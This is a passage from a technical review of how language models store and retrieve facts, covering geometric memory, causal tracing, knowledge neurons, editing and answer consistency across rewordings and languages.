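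Keys can explain this difference. If the same four sentences always precede a person's employer, all four together can serve as the key. A question supplies only the name, which may overlap too little with that key to retrieve the employer. When the text varies, only the name reliably precedes the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes fit this account. After a model trained on varied biographies, the probes could read a person's attributes from the hidden state at the name itself.

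Varied wording doesn't help if every sentence gives the two names in the same order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. Models can usually reverse the statement when it is in the prompt, so they can handle the relation but have difficulty retrieving the fact from their weights.

Kohonen's associative memory has the same limitation, because a stored table v kᵀ leads only from key to value. Multiplying the table's transpose by v would return k, but a transformer only runs forwards. To answer the reversed question, it needs a second table, k vᵀ, and sentences with B first would lead training to add one. The usual remedies fit this explanation. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several that add reversed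 or reordered copies of the training text.

Zhang's implied facts also raised accuracy on reverse questions, from 52.5 to 97.5 per cent in the smaller Llama. Word order may explain some of this gain. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the cities come before the country, so the answer to the direct question appears first.

### Word statistics over the course of training

If models begin with co-occurrence, their predictions early in training should resemble those based on simple word counts. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured this resemblance in more than 1,400 versions of models saved during training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the models' predictions with those of n-gram models, which count sequences of n words. A one-word model predicts "radium"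 from how common the word is, a two-word model from how often it follows "discovered", and a four-word model from how often it follows "Marie Curie discovered".

The models' predictions first correlated most strongly with the frequencies of single words, then with those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. Two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, went through the same phases as transformers. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that the models assigned to words.

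That figure reveals little about how models store facts, although it seems to favour the statistical-coordination reading. The researchers chose test sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which rules out nearly all sentences about named people and places. Even for the Curie fact, a close match with n-gram counts would not show which reading is right. "Marie Curie discovered radium" is a four-word sequence, so a model with a perfect internal record of the discovery would also give "radium" a high probability.

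*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet and colleagues, 2025) tracked models as they learned facts from invented biographies. The models first learned the overall distribution of answers, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Their accuracy about individuals then plateaued for a long time while the attention connections needed for recall formed. The models learned who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau resembles the stage at which Nichani and colleagues' simplified model relied on the relation alone.

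*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found a related change in models trained on child-directed speech. Some tokens in the training data stood for things in the child's surroundings, and others stood for spoken words. Early in training, how much a thing's token helped the model predict the spoken word for it depended on how often the two had occurred together. Later improvements did not follow those counts. A model can therefore rely on co-occurrence at first and then move beyond it, as long as training continues to reward more than co-occurrence.

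### Facts stored as a map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model can go beyond the pairs it has memorised. Their task resembles a map with thousands of roads leading out of a central city. Each road passes through its own villages and ends at its own port. The places are named with arbitrary numbers. During training, the model memorises which places are next to each other, in both directions. It then receives the name of a port and must list the places on the road from the city to that port.

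The researchers gave the model complete roads for only some of the ports (75 per cent in the largest experiments) and tested it on the rest. For a test road, the model had learned every link between neighbours but had never been trained on the whole route. Naming the first village is the hard part, because the city has thousands of neighbours. After that, each place is the next neighbour of the one before it.

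A model that only looks up stored pairs can find the first village by starting from the port and recalling the place before it, then the place before that, and so on back to the city. Transformers can represent such a chain of look-ups, but learning one should be very hard. If training rewards only the final answer, getting some of the steps right earns no more credit than getting none right. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, so the model would have to find the correct one among a vast number of wrong ones with nothing to guide it.

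Other experiments let models get around this difficulty. Some included shorter roads, so a model could start with easy cases, and some tested routes that overlapped with training routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed these aids. Their roads were all the same length and shared no villages, and in the strictest version they trained the model only on the first village. On maps with as many as 50,000 places, a 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on unseen roads. With 10,000 roads, a guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. Models also did far better than chance on roads of up to ten steps.

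The result is more surprising because models trained to predict the next token fail when the same kind of map is in the prompt, picking a road at random even on small maps. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed that version of the task in 2024 to cause this failure. The reversal curse shows the opposite pattern, since models can use a fact in the prompt more freely than one in their weights.

The explanation lies in the places' embeddings. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of place u. In the simplest associative memory, the model's score for v as a neighbour of u is

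Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where the embeddings are arbitrary and the matrix W stores all the links. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, the simplest form of the score is

Φ(u) · Φ(v)

with no matrix of links between the embeddings. The links are implicit in where training has placed the embeddings. Two places can have a high score because they are close together on the map, even if they never occurred together in training.

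The researchers found that the embeddings of a port and a first village pointed in more similar directions if the two places were on the same road. A model can therefore find the right road by picking the neighbour of the city whose embedding is most similar to the port's, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of look-ups. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, leaving only look-up, the models failed at the task.

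Geometric memory may also offer another way to think about the reversal curse. The product Φ(u) · Φ(v) is the same in either order, whereas a look-up table can store a link in only one direction. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest a connection but don't claim to have established it. On their large maps, models solved the task only when trained on links in both directions, so they did not overcome the curse on their own.

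### Why models form a map

The geometry also appeared in models trained only on pairs of neighbours, with no roads to find, so the need for a map to find roads can't be the only reason it forms. When these models were then trained to name the first village on some roads, they did well on roads they hadn't seen.

Nichani and colleagues' theory suggests that the models had room for a look-up table, since a matrix about 400 numbers wide has roughly 160,000 entries, enough for the links in these maps. In a direct test on small maps, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, and the same models memorised every link by look-up, so the architecture did not prevent it. Turning off weight decay and dropout, two common techniques that discourage complex solutions, did not remove the geometry.

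Look-up isn't harder to learn, either. On small maps, sufficiently wide models could form a look-up table in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry is also not much more compact. A road network like this one has about as many links as places, so a list of links takes little more information than a position for each place. By the measures the researchers used, look-up was at most twice as complex.

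Models learn a geometric representation even when they could use look-up, which is quicker to learn and about as simple. The researchers call this the memorisation puzzle. They acknowledge that a subtler measure of simplicity might explain this, but they haven't found one.

They can say more about where the geometry comes from. Write the links as a table A, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. If every link runs both ways, the table is a sum of patterns:

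A = λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + λ₂e₂e₂ᵀ + …

Each e, called an eigenvector, gives every place a number, and its λ measures how strong the pattern is. Multiplying A by itself gives the number of two-step routes between any two places, and multiplying ℓ copies together gives the number of ℓ-step routes. The patterns stay the same, but their strengths become λ₁^ℓ, λ₂^ℓ and so on. A pattern twice as strong as another in A is 32 times as strong for five-step routes. The strongest patterns therefore carry most of the information about the map's overall layout, and embeddings built from them reflect that layout even though training supplied only single steps.

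In a very simple model with nothing between its input and output embeddings, training did keep mainly the strongest patterns of a closely related table, even when the embeddings had more dimensions than there were places, so lack of space was not the cause. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give only a partial proof of why this happens. The simple model also can't form an ordinary look-up table, so it doesn't explain why a transformer that could form either a table or a map learns the map. The transformers' geometry was less tidy than the simple model's. The researchers conjecture that some look-up remains mixed in with it, but they don't know how to separate the two in a network with many layers.

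This kind of memory fits neither reading of stored facts neatly. The embeddings are organised internal states that let the model make inferences it never practised, as the stable-representation reading predicts. But the model doesn't store the link between two neighbouring villages separately. The link depends on the positions of both villages' embeddings, which depend on all the links around them, so it may be hard to change one link without disturbing others.

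### From neighbours to subjects and relations

Links between neighbouring villages are simpler than facts like (Marie Curie, discovered, radium) because the links are all of the same kind. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues extended the idea to facts with several relations in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026). They gave each of 4,096 invented subjects a random answer from a shared pool for each of up to 16 relations, then trained one-layer transformers to recall the answers.

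The trained embedding of each subject was approximately a sum of its answers, like the blend for "Curie" in Nichani and colleagues' attention-only version. The MLP layer picked out the answer that matched the relation in the prompt. To check this, the researchers froze the trained MLP, invented new facts, and calculated new subject embeddings that contained the new answers, without further training. The model recalled many of the new facts correctly. The MLP had learned to select an answer from those stored in the subject's embedding.

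When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values instead, the MLP and attention weights had to store the facts. With 16 relations, these models needed embeddings of at least 512 dimensions for perfect recall, compared with 128 when the embeddings could change. Letting the embeddings change moves facts into them but doesn't reduce the total space the facts take up, since each subject has its own embedding and the theoretical construction uses a similar total number of weights.

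Models that were too small to store all their facts made different errors depending on how they stored them, so a model's errors can reveal something about its storage that its correct answers don't. With trainable embeddings, between 78 and 84 per cent of errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as "Warsaw" when asked what Curie discovered, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. In a comparison at similar accuracy, these errors made up 84 per cent of the total with trainable embeddings and 39 per cent with frozen ones.

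### How far the results carry over

These experiments suggest that the training text affects storage at least as much as the architecture. A model trained on a single fixed passage learns to recite it. Training on plain statements in several wordings allows the model to answer direct questions, but it may learn little more than which terms appear together. Text that presents a fact from both directions, or makes the model connect it with something else, helps the model store the fact in a form it can use in more ways. A map-like geometry has a clear advantage only when facts are connected. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that look-up is enough to explain how models recall unrelated facts.

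A large model's training text probably contains all these cases. Marie Curie appears in thousands of different wordings, often with radium mentioned first, whereas an obscure chemist may appear in one biography copied across several websites. If the controlled results carry over, one model could store Curie's discoveries flexibly and the chemist's only as a familiar sequence of words. Zhang's experiments support this more directly than the others because they used pretrained models with billions of parameters. But Zhang and colleagues planted only a few dozen facts by fine-tuning, and they warn that models may learn differently during pretraining.

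The evidence for geometric memory in large models is weaker. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used small and medium-sized models trained from scratch on numbered places. They describe results on implicit reasoning in natural language as mixed. A real name can also take several tokens, so the model has to build its representation of a person over several layers instead of reading it from a single embedding.

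Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar structure in five pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict an answer from the hidden state at the end of the subject's name. On Wikipedia facts that the models already knew, the probes' first choice was right 53 to 55 per cent of the time in the three models tested this way, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers. Large models therefore gather a subject's attributes in a form that a linear probe can read, but the probe results don't establish that the models themselves read them out this way. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by intervening only in their small models.

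## Inspecting trained models: where a fact lies and how it is recalled

To test whether a large model uses the information that a probe can read, researchers change the model's hidden states or weights and see how this affects its answer to a question. The two methods have not always located a fact in the same part of the model.

### Causal tracing

The best-known method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). It runs one prompt through the model under three conditions.

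The first run is clean. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state along the way. In the second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researchers put back the hidden state they saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. They repeat this third run for each token and layer in turn, and calculate

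total effect = P_clean(Seattle) − P_noisy(Seattle)

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_noisy(Seattle)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.6 in the clean run, 0.1 with noise, and 0.4 after one state is restored. The total effect is 0.5, and restoring that state recovers 0.3.

The total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring states in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there. The new discovery was the effect at the subject's last token, where restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

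Meng and colleagues tested whether a restored state helps only because it identifies the building the sentence is about. They restored states again while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so identifying the subject was not enough. States from higher layers still helped, presumably because the MLP layers had already added their contribution. Holding the attention outputs instead made no similar difference.

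Meng and colleagues concluded that each middle MLP layer takes in a hidden state that identifies the subject and adds some of the subject's properties to it. These additions build up over several layers until attention copies the sum to the last token. *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) reproduces the tracing on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, where MLPs mattered most relative to attention in layers 3 to 10.

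Causal tracing partly answers one of the four questions about a stored fact, namely where it is located. It identifies the token and layers at which the model carries out a decisive step in recalling the fact, but the weights responsible for that step could still be spread over many layers and shared with thousands of other facts.

### Tracing and editing disagree

To connect the traces with weights, Meng and colleagues used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of a single middle MLP layer, and the model then gave a new answer. Many other researchers have checked their own claims about where facts are stored in the same way. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that this check is incomplete. A successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the trace is stronger, that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better.

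According to the summary in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), the paper's main finding was that the layer where editing works best is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing picks out. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit at almost any layer could add enough of "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle", wherever "Seattle" came from. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer is little evidence that training stored the original fact there.

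Benz and colleagues also found that the layer where the trace peaks changes with the wording. In GPT-2 XL, the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third sentence. They tried only a handful of facts, to demonstrate their software, and the layers tended to fall in the same region. That fits Meng's broad claim about the middle layers, but the variation makes it hard to say that a fact is stored in any one layer.

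One of Benz and colleagues' examples also shows how a word association can be mistaken for a fact. They converted the hidden state at each layer directly into scores for the next word, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer. With "The Space Needle is located in downtown", "Seattle" was already among the top ten words at layer 3, although the trace pointed to layer 18. When they moved "downtown" to the start of a longer sentence, the early "Seattle" disappeared. They think the early layers were simply matching "downtown" with "Seattle".

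### Recall in two stages

Causal tracing also suggests the order in which the steps of recall happen. In a GPT-style model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so when the model processes "Curie" in "Marie Curie discovered", the relation that specifies which fact is needed has not yet appeared. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) summarises the usual account, based on Meng's work and a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. In this account, the hidden state at the subject first accumulates attributes, largely regardless of the relation, and the model selects the relevant attribute later, at the last token of the prompt.

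The hidden state for "Curie" would then hold a blend of her attributes, as the subject embeddings did in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, and attention at "discovered" would help pick out radium. If this account is right, the model builds up a description of the subject and then extracts part of it, rather than retrieving a fact stored as a complete triple.

But the order of events might simply result from the rule that a token can't use information from later tokens. Guo and colleagues tested this on two models without that rule, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These are masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words and can use the words on both sides. "Curie" can therefore, from the start, take in information from "discovered".

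The researchers adapted causal tracing by hiding the subject instead of adding noise to it, and measured what share of the lost probability each restoration recovered. In LLaDA, the decisive steps again occurred at the subject, but in much earlier layers: restoring the first nine recovered 94 per cent. The attention part of the first layer recovered 24 per cent on its own, and the MLP parts of the next eight layers together recovered 78 per cent.

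No single MLP layer accounted for more than about 3 per cent. Eight separate contributions of that size would add up to 24 per cent at most, so the 78 per cent must come from layers that build on one another during recall. A trace can also mislead. The second site of recall that appeared in layers 18 to 25 when ten neighbouring layers were restored at a time turned out to be an accumulation of small, redundant effects.

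Guo and colleagues tested what the first attention layer contributes by restricting where the subject's tokens could get information. The layer kept 84 per cent of its effect when these tokens could take information only from the words expressing the relation, but 21 per cent when they could take it only from one another. So the model combines "Curie" and "discovered" before its MLP layers retrieve anything, and the retrieval key depends on how the sentence words the relation.

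Guo and colleagues support this with a separate experiment, in which they used the subject's hidden state to search a collection of written facts, four about each subject. When they subtracted what the relation words had contributed to that state in the first attention layer, the search still identified the right subject every time but found the right fact no more often than chance.

The models could use the text on both sides of a word, but this did not make their facts reversible. LLaDA needed a separate entry for each direction, as a Kohonen memory does. Before any edit, it gave the intended answer to 22.4 per cent of reverse questions about a set of new facts, and this barely changed, to 22.5 per cent, after the researchers wrote those facts into its early MLP layers from subject to object only. The figure rose to 42.0 per cent when they also wrote the facts from object to subject, and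 to 63.2 per cent when they fitted both edits to many partly hidden versions of each sentence.

Comparing the architectures suggests that MLP look-up at the subject isn't unique to GPT-style models. The separation between gathering attributes and choosing among them seems to depend on the direction of attention. However, both diffusion models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and two models are too few to represent the alternative architectures.

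### Knowledge neurons

A more specific claim about location concerns single neurons, each of which is one number in the expanded list inside an MLP layer. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the idea to 2021 work by Geva and colleagues, who treated the first weight matrix of an MLP layer as a set of keys and the second as their values. They found neurons that responded to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that some neurons store facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and called them knowledge neurons.

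To find these neurons, researchers usually raise a neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and add up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They select the neurons with the largest totals as candidates. Dai and colleagues then amplified or suppressed the candidates to check that the model's answer became more or less likely.

If a few neurons really store the fact about Ottawa, the search should find the same ones for "The capital of Canada is" and "Canada's capital is". Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They used ParaRel, a dataset that words each fact in several ways, and gave each fact a score:

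consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

This is a lenient measure, because a neuron doesn't have to appear for every wording. Chen and colleagues also repeated the search with three methods and counted a fact as inconsistent only if all three scored it below a cut-off. By that standard, 42 per cent of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55 per cent in LLaMA2-7B and 77 per cent in LLaMA3-8B. In one of their examples, the neurons found for a politician's office changed when the wording went from "has the position of" to "holds the position of".

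The percentages depend on the cut-off. When the researchers chose the value that best separated two groups of facts, the figures became 53, 70 and 70 per cent. The average scores are more informative. In LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, and even consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19. Most of the neurons found for a "consistent" fact therefore appeared for just one wording.

The low scores could partly reflect errors in the search. The three methods are variants of one technique, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried erasing facts by setting the weights of the neurons they had found to zero. When they zeroed those weights for one wording in LLaMA3-8B, the edit scored 0.30 out of 1 on other wordings of consistent facts and 0.04 on other wordings of inconsistent ones.

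Erasing the neurons for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated facts alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly doubled. Erasing a wording's own neurons scored only 0.34 on that same wording, so even there the search had missed much of what produces the answer. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own few neurons, whether one set or several.

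Chen and colleagues propose a replacement called query localization, in which neurons belong to a query, meaning one wording of a question, and attention selects which neurons the model uses. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the neurons for the current query became less active, while those for other wordings of the same fact changed little. This shows that the neurons depend on attention, but not clearly that attention chooses between separate stores, because an MLP layer would also respond less if attention supplied it with less information.

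Chen and colleagues' results concern how facts are accessed as well as where they are stored, and fit Kohonen's model, in which a new wording means a different key. They regard the original knowledge neuron thesis as a simplification that holds for some facts, and speculate that these are the ones a model has learned best. They say that *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* also argues that the thesis oversimplifies.

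### One fact, several tasks

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, varied the task as well as the wording. They tested the same facts by asking models to complete a sentence, fill a gap, answer an open question, choose the right option from a list, choose a wrong one, and judge whether a statement was true.

If all six tasks drew on one store, a model that had learned a fact for one task should be able to use it for every other task it could already do. Elhelo and colleagues checked this on 230 facts in 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. They predicted when a fact f should become available on a task t:

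E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other tasks), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the first saved version that reliably gives the fact on that task, E(f, other tasks) is the first that gives it on any other task, and E(t) is the first that can do the task for at least a quarter of the facts. The prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of the testable pairs of facts and tasks, and for 50.3 per cent in a model with 32 billion parameters.

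A single store could explain some of these failures. Choosing "Paris" from a list takes less knowledge than producing it unaided, so a memory that strengthened gradually would support the first task before the second. The results partly fit this explanation. When a fact first appeared on a choosing or judging task, it carried over to another task by the expected time in only 3 to 42 per cent of cases, excluding transfer to the true-or-false task. The range was 40 to 90 per cent for facts that first appeared on a task that required producing the answer. But memory strength can't easily explain why a model that could produce an answer in one format so often failed in another.

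Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the weights involved, in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact-task pair, they trained a mask, which is a list of neurons and attention heads to switch off. The training rewarded masks that met three conditions: (1) switching off the listed parts removed the answer on that task, (2) copying their activity into a run with the subject's name blanked out restored the answer, and (3) neither operation affected other facts on the same task or the same fact on other tasks.

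They found such masks for every model. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts listed for a country's official language cut accuracy on the target task by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by no more than 8 per cent. Copying the activity back restored 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy.

These masks come from a search that rewards separation, so they prove that separable parts exist but don't rule out shared ones. The model could store a fact once and reach it by different routes in different tasks, and a mask might then cut a route without changing the stored fact. Elhelo and colleagues caution that a mask needn't contain everything that encodes a fact, and that they haven't counted how many sets of parts encode it. The experiment also used only facts that the models answered well in every format.

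The masks that switched off a task's own parts had less effect when the models reasoned in writing before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. On questions about which country a landmark is in, they cut Gemma-2-9B's direct accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent but its accuracy with written reasoning by only 12 to 30 per cent. Switching off the most damaging set of parts from a different task cut direct accuracy by at most 8 per cent and accuracy with reasoning by 11 to 31 per cent. A model that writes out what it knows seems to retrieve the fact in several formats, which gives it other ways to reach the answer but also makes it depend on more parts.

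This study is mainly about how facts are accessed, and it shows that the way a user asks for a fact affects which weights the model needs to produce it.

### Weights that few texts use

None of these methods directly shows how well a model retains a fact after damage that didn't target it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) come closer in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed parts of a model's weights without choosing any particular fact, then compared how much different abilities declined.

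They chose the parts by curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction. A passage the model has memorised word for word has high curvature in some directions, because a slight change to the weights in those directions spoils it. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when averaged over a large body of text, while directions the model uses for many texts keep their curvature. Removing the flattest directions should therefore do the most damage to memories that help with only a few texts.

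To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2-7B. For each MLP matrix, they recorded the lists of numbers going in and how changes in the output would affect the error. The main patterns in the two records, v_j for the input and u_i for the output, let them rewrite the matrix as a sum:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

Each term is the same kind of table as a stored fact in Kohonen's memory, though here a term isn't a fact. The researchers estimated each term's curvature as λ_i μ_j, the product of the strengths of its two patterns. In only three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the terms with the highest estimates until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest.

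| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions answered from the weights | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

The second row shows that the model could still read a question and find the answer in a text, so its losses on the third row came mainly from worse recall of facts. Recalling facts therefore depends more than reading or reasoning does on weights that the model uses for few texts. The dependence is only partial, since the model kept at least about three-quarters of its accuracy without a source text. It also isn't unique to stored facts, since performance on mathematics fell more than factual recall did.

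These figures describe one kind of damage. Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit and how much to delete because those choices suppressed memorised passages well. Random damage of the same size might spare facts, as rounding the weights to 8 bits did in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Merullo and colleagues also warn that deleted passages may well resurface after further training.

The losses varied greatly between facts. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. Merullo and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the training text mentions each kind of fact, but they had no direct count for this model. They ranked the relations by how readily an earlier model had formed linear structure for them. A relation has linear structure if a single matrix and a fixed shift, the same for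 every subject, roughly convert the subject's hidden state s into that of the answer o:

o ≈ W_r s + b_r

One such map for "largest city" would have to work for Japan, Brazil and every other country. There may be no comparable map for chief executives, in which case the model would have to store each one separately. Common relations also tend to have linear structure, so the experiment doesn't show whether repetition or a shared map protects them.

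## Asking the same question in many ways

Researchers can also ask a model for the same fact in different wordings, without examining or changing its internals. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built the ParaRel dataset for this purpose in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, and Chen and colleagues later used it in their search for knowledge neurons. ParaRel contains 328 gap-filling sentences for 38 relations. An experimenter puts the same subject into every sentence for a relation and checks whether the model always fills the gap with the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

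*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the consistency test covers only relations with a single correct answer and has the model choose from a fixed list. Even so, every model that Elazar and colleagues tested had poor consistency, though it varied greatly between relations.

### Steady scores, changing answers

Newer models still change their answers when the wording changes, but their overall scores don't show it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions and mathematics problems to 13 models, from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They used another model to reword each question and discarded rewordings that changed its meaning or barely changed its words. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of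 cases that both had the same meaning. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so chance could not explain differences in a model's answers.

On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent correctly in the original wording. Its score was 38.4 per cent when based on its most common result across all the wordings of each question. Yet for 29.7 per cent of the questions, its grade varied with the wording. The overall score barely changed because GPT-4.1 gained about as many questions from rewording as it lost.

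The grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and a model counted as consistent on a question if its grade stayed the same, even if it replaced one wrong answer with another. The smallest Qwen 3 model answered almost none of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its grade still varied on 8 per cent of them because it sometimes gave a wrong answer and sometimes declined to answer.

Some models answered many more questions correctly in at least one wording than in the original wording, with a gap of about 30 percentage points in some cases. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have knowledge they can't reliably retrieve. But a model that answers a question in several wordings also has several chances to guess right. Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the hidden knowledge by having models reword each question before answering, which has a similar problem.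 GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, so it attempted far more questions and got a smaller share of them right.

Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and written reasoning improved consistency further, but neither eliminated the inconsistency. A changed answer also doesn't show how much changed inside the model. If one wording gives "radium" a probability of 0.41 and "polonium" 0.40, a tiny shift is enough to put "polonium" first.

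### The same fact in other languages

Translating a question changes nearly all its words. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, extended ParaRel to 45 other languages and found that two multilingual models handled rewordings even less consistently in those languages than in English. Such failures may occur because a model stores a separate copy of each fact for each language and lacks some of the copies.

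Studies of models' internals suggest instead that a model may fail to give a fact in a language such as Thai even though it has already retrieved it. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) reports that multilingual models represent facts in a form shared across languages through most of their layers, and switch to a language-specific form only in the last few. Errors in this switch often produced a wrong answer in one language even when the model answered correctly in others. A simple linear map that bypassed the last layers improved accuracy and consistency between languages. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes the shared stage as centred on English, with the model retrieving the fact in English and then translating it.

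Combining several of a model's responses in one language should bring out the right answer if those responses are only more scattered than in other languages, but not if the model has learned a false answer, which it should give every time. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that combining responses improved the transfer of knowledge between languages by up to 12 percentage points. This suggests that much of the gap between languages comes from scatter, although a weakly stored fact could produce scattered answers too.

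### How far the hidden state moves

These experiments all compare a model's answers, whereas *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states that precede the answers. The researchers collected 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems, and asked about each in its original form and in versions that changed the wording, format, surrounding context or language. They put the resulting 76,766 queries to 16 open models from four families.

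For each query, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer, in the final quarter of the model's layers. They converted these states into a common form to compare them across layers, then averaged them for each item under each condition t, such as "in another language". This average is written v_t, and the average for the original question is v₀.

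Asking in French moves the hidden states for all facts in a similar way, which reveals little about any one fact. Shi and colleagues therefore used other items to find the rotation, scaling and shift, together written A_t, that best turn the French states back into the original ones. Whatever difference remains for a given fact is its own drift:

d_t = |A_t(v_t) − v₀| / β

where the bars mean the length of the difference and β is the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. A drift of 1 means that the fact has moved as far as the usual distance from one such fact to another. The researchers take the median drift over the conditions, average it over the layers to get D, and define latent state stability as

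LSS = 1 / (1 + D)

An item that doesn't move scores 1, and one with a drift of 1 scores 0.5.

Their other measure, knowledge topology stability (KTS), concerns how facts are arranged relative to one another. Suppose that, for questions about who discovered what, the state for Marie Curie is closer to Pierre Curie's than to Alexander Fleming's. The same should hold when the questions are in French. For each relation, Shi and colleagues calculate the distances between all pairs of items under two conditions and compare the order of those distances:

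KTS = average of Spearman(distances under t, distances under t′)

Spearman's correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. KTS describes a whole relation, so every fact in it has the same score.

The table gives the results on facts for the two largest models in each family.

| Model | Accuracy | LSS | KTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.825 | 0.445 | 0.847 |
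| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.866 | 0.394 | 0.828 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.865 | 0.562 | 0.904 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.903 | 0.440 | 0.856 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.519 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.892 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.785 | 0.638 | 0.923 |

In the Qwen and OLMo families, the largest model is more accurate than the next largest but less stable, so stability does not rise steadily with size or accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B's LSS of 0.394 corresponds to a drift of about 1.5, which means that changing the form of a question typically moves a fact further than the usual distance between two different facts. The model still answers most of the questions correctly, so much of the movement must be in directions that don't affect the answer. Shi and colleagues point out that many different hidden states can produce the same word.

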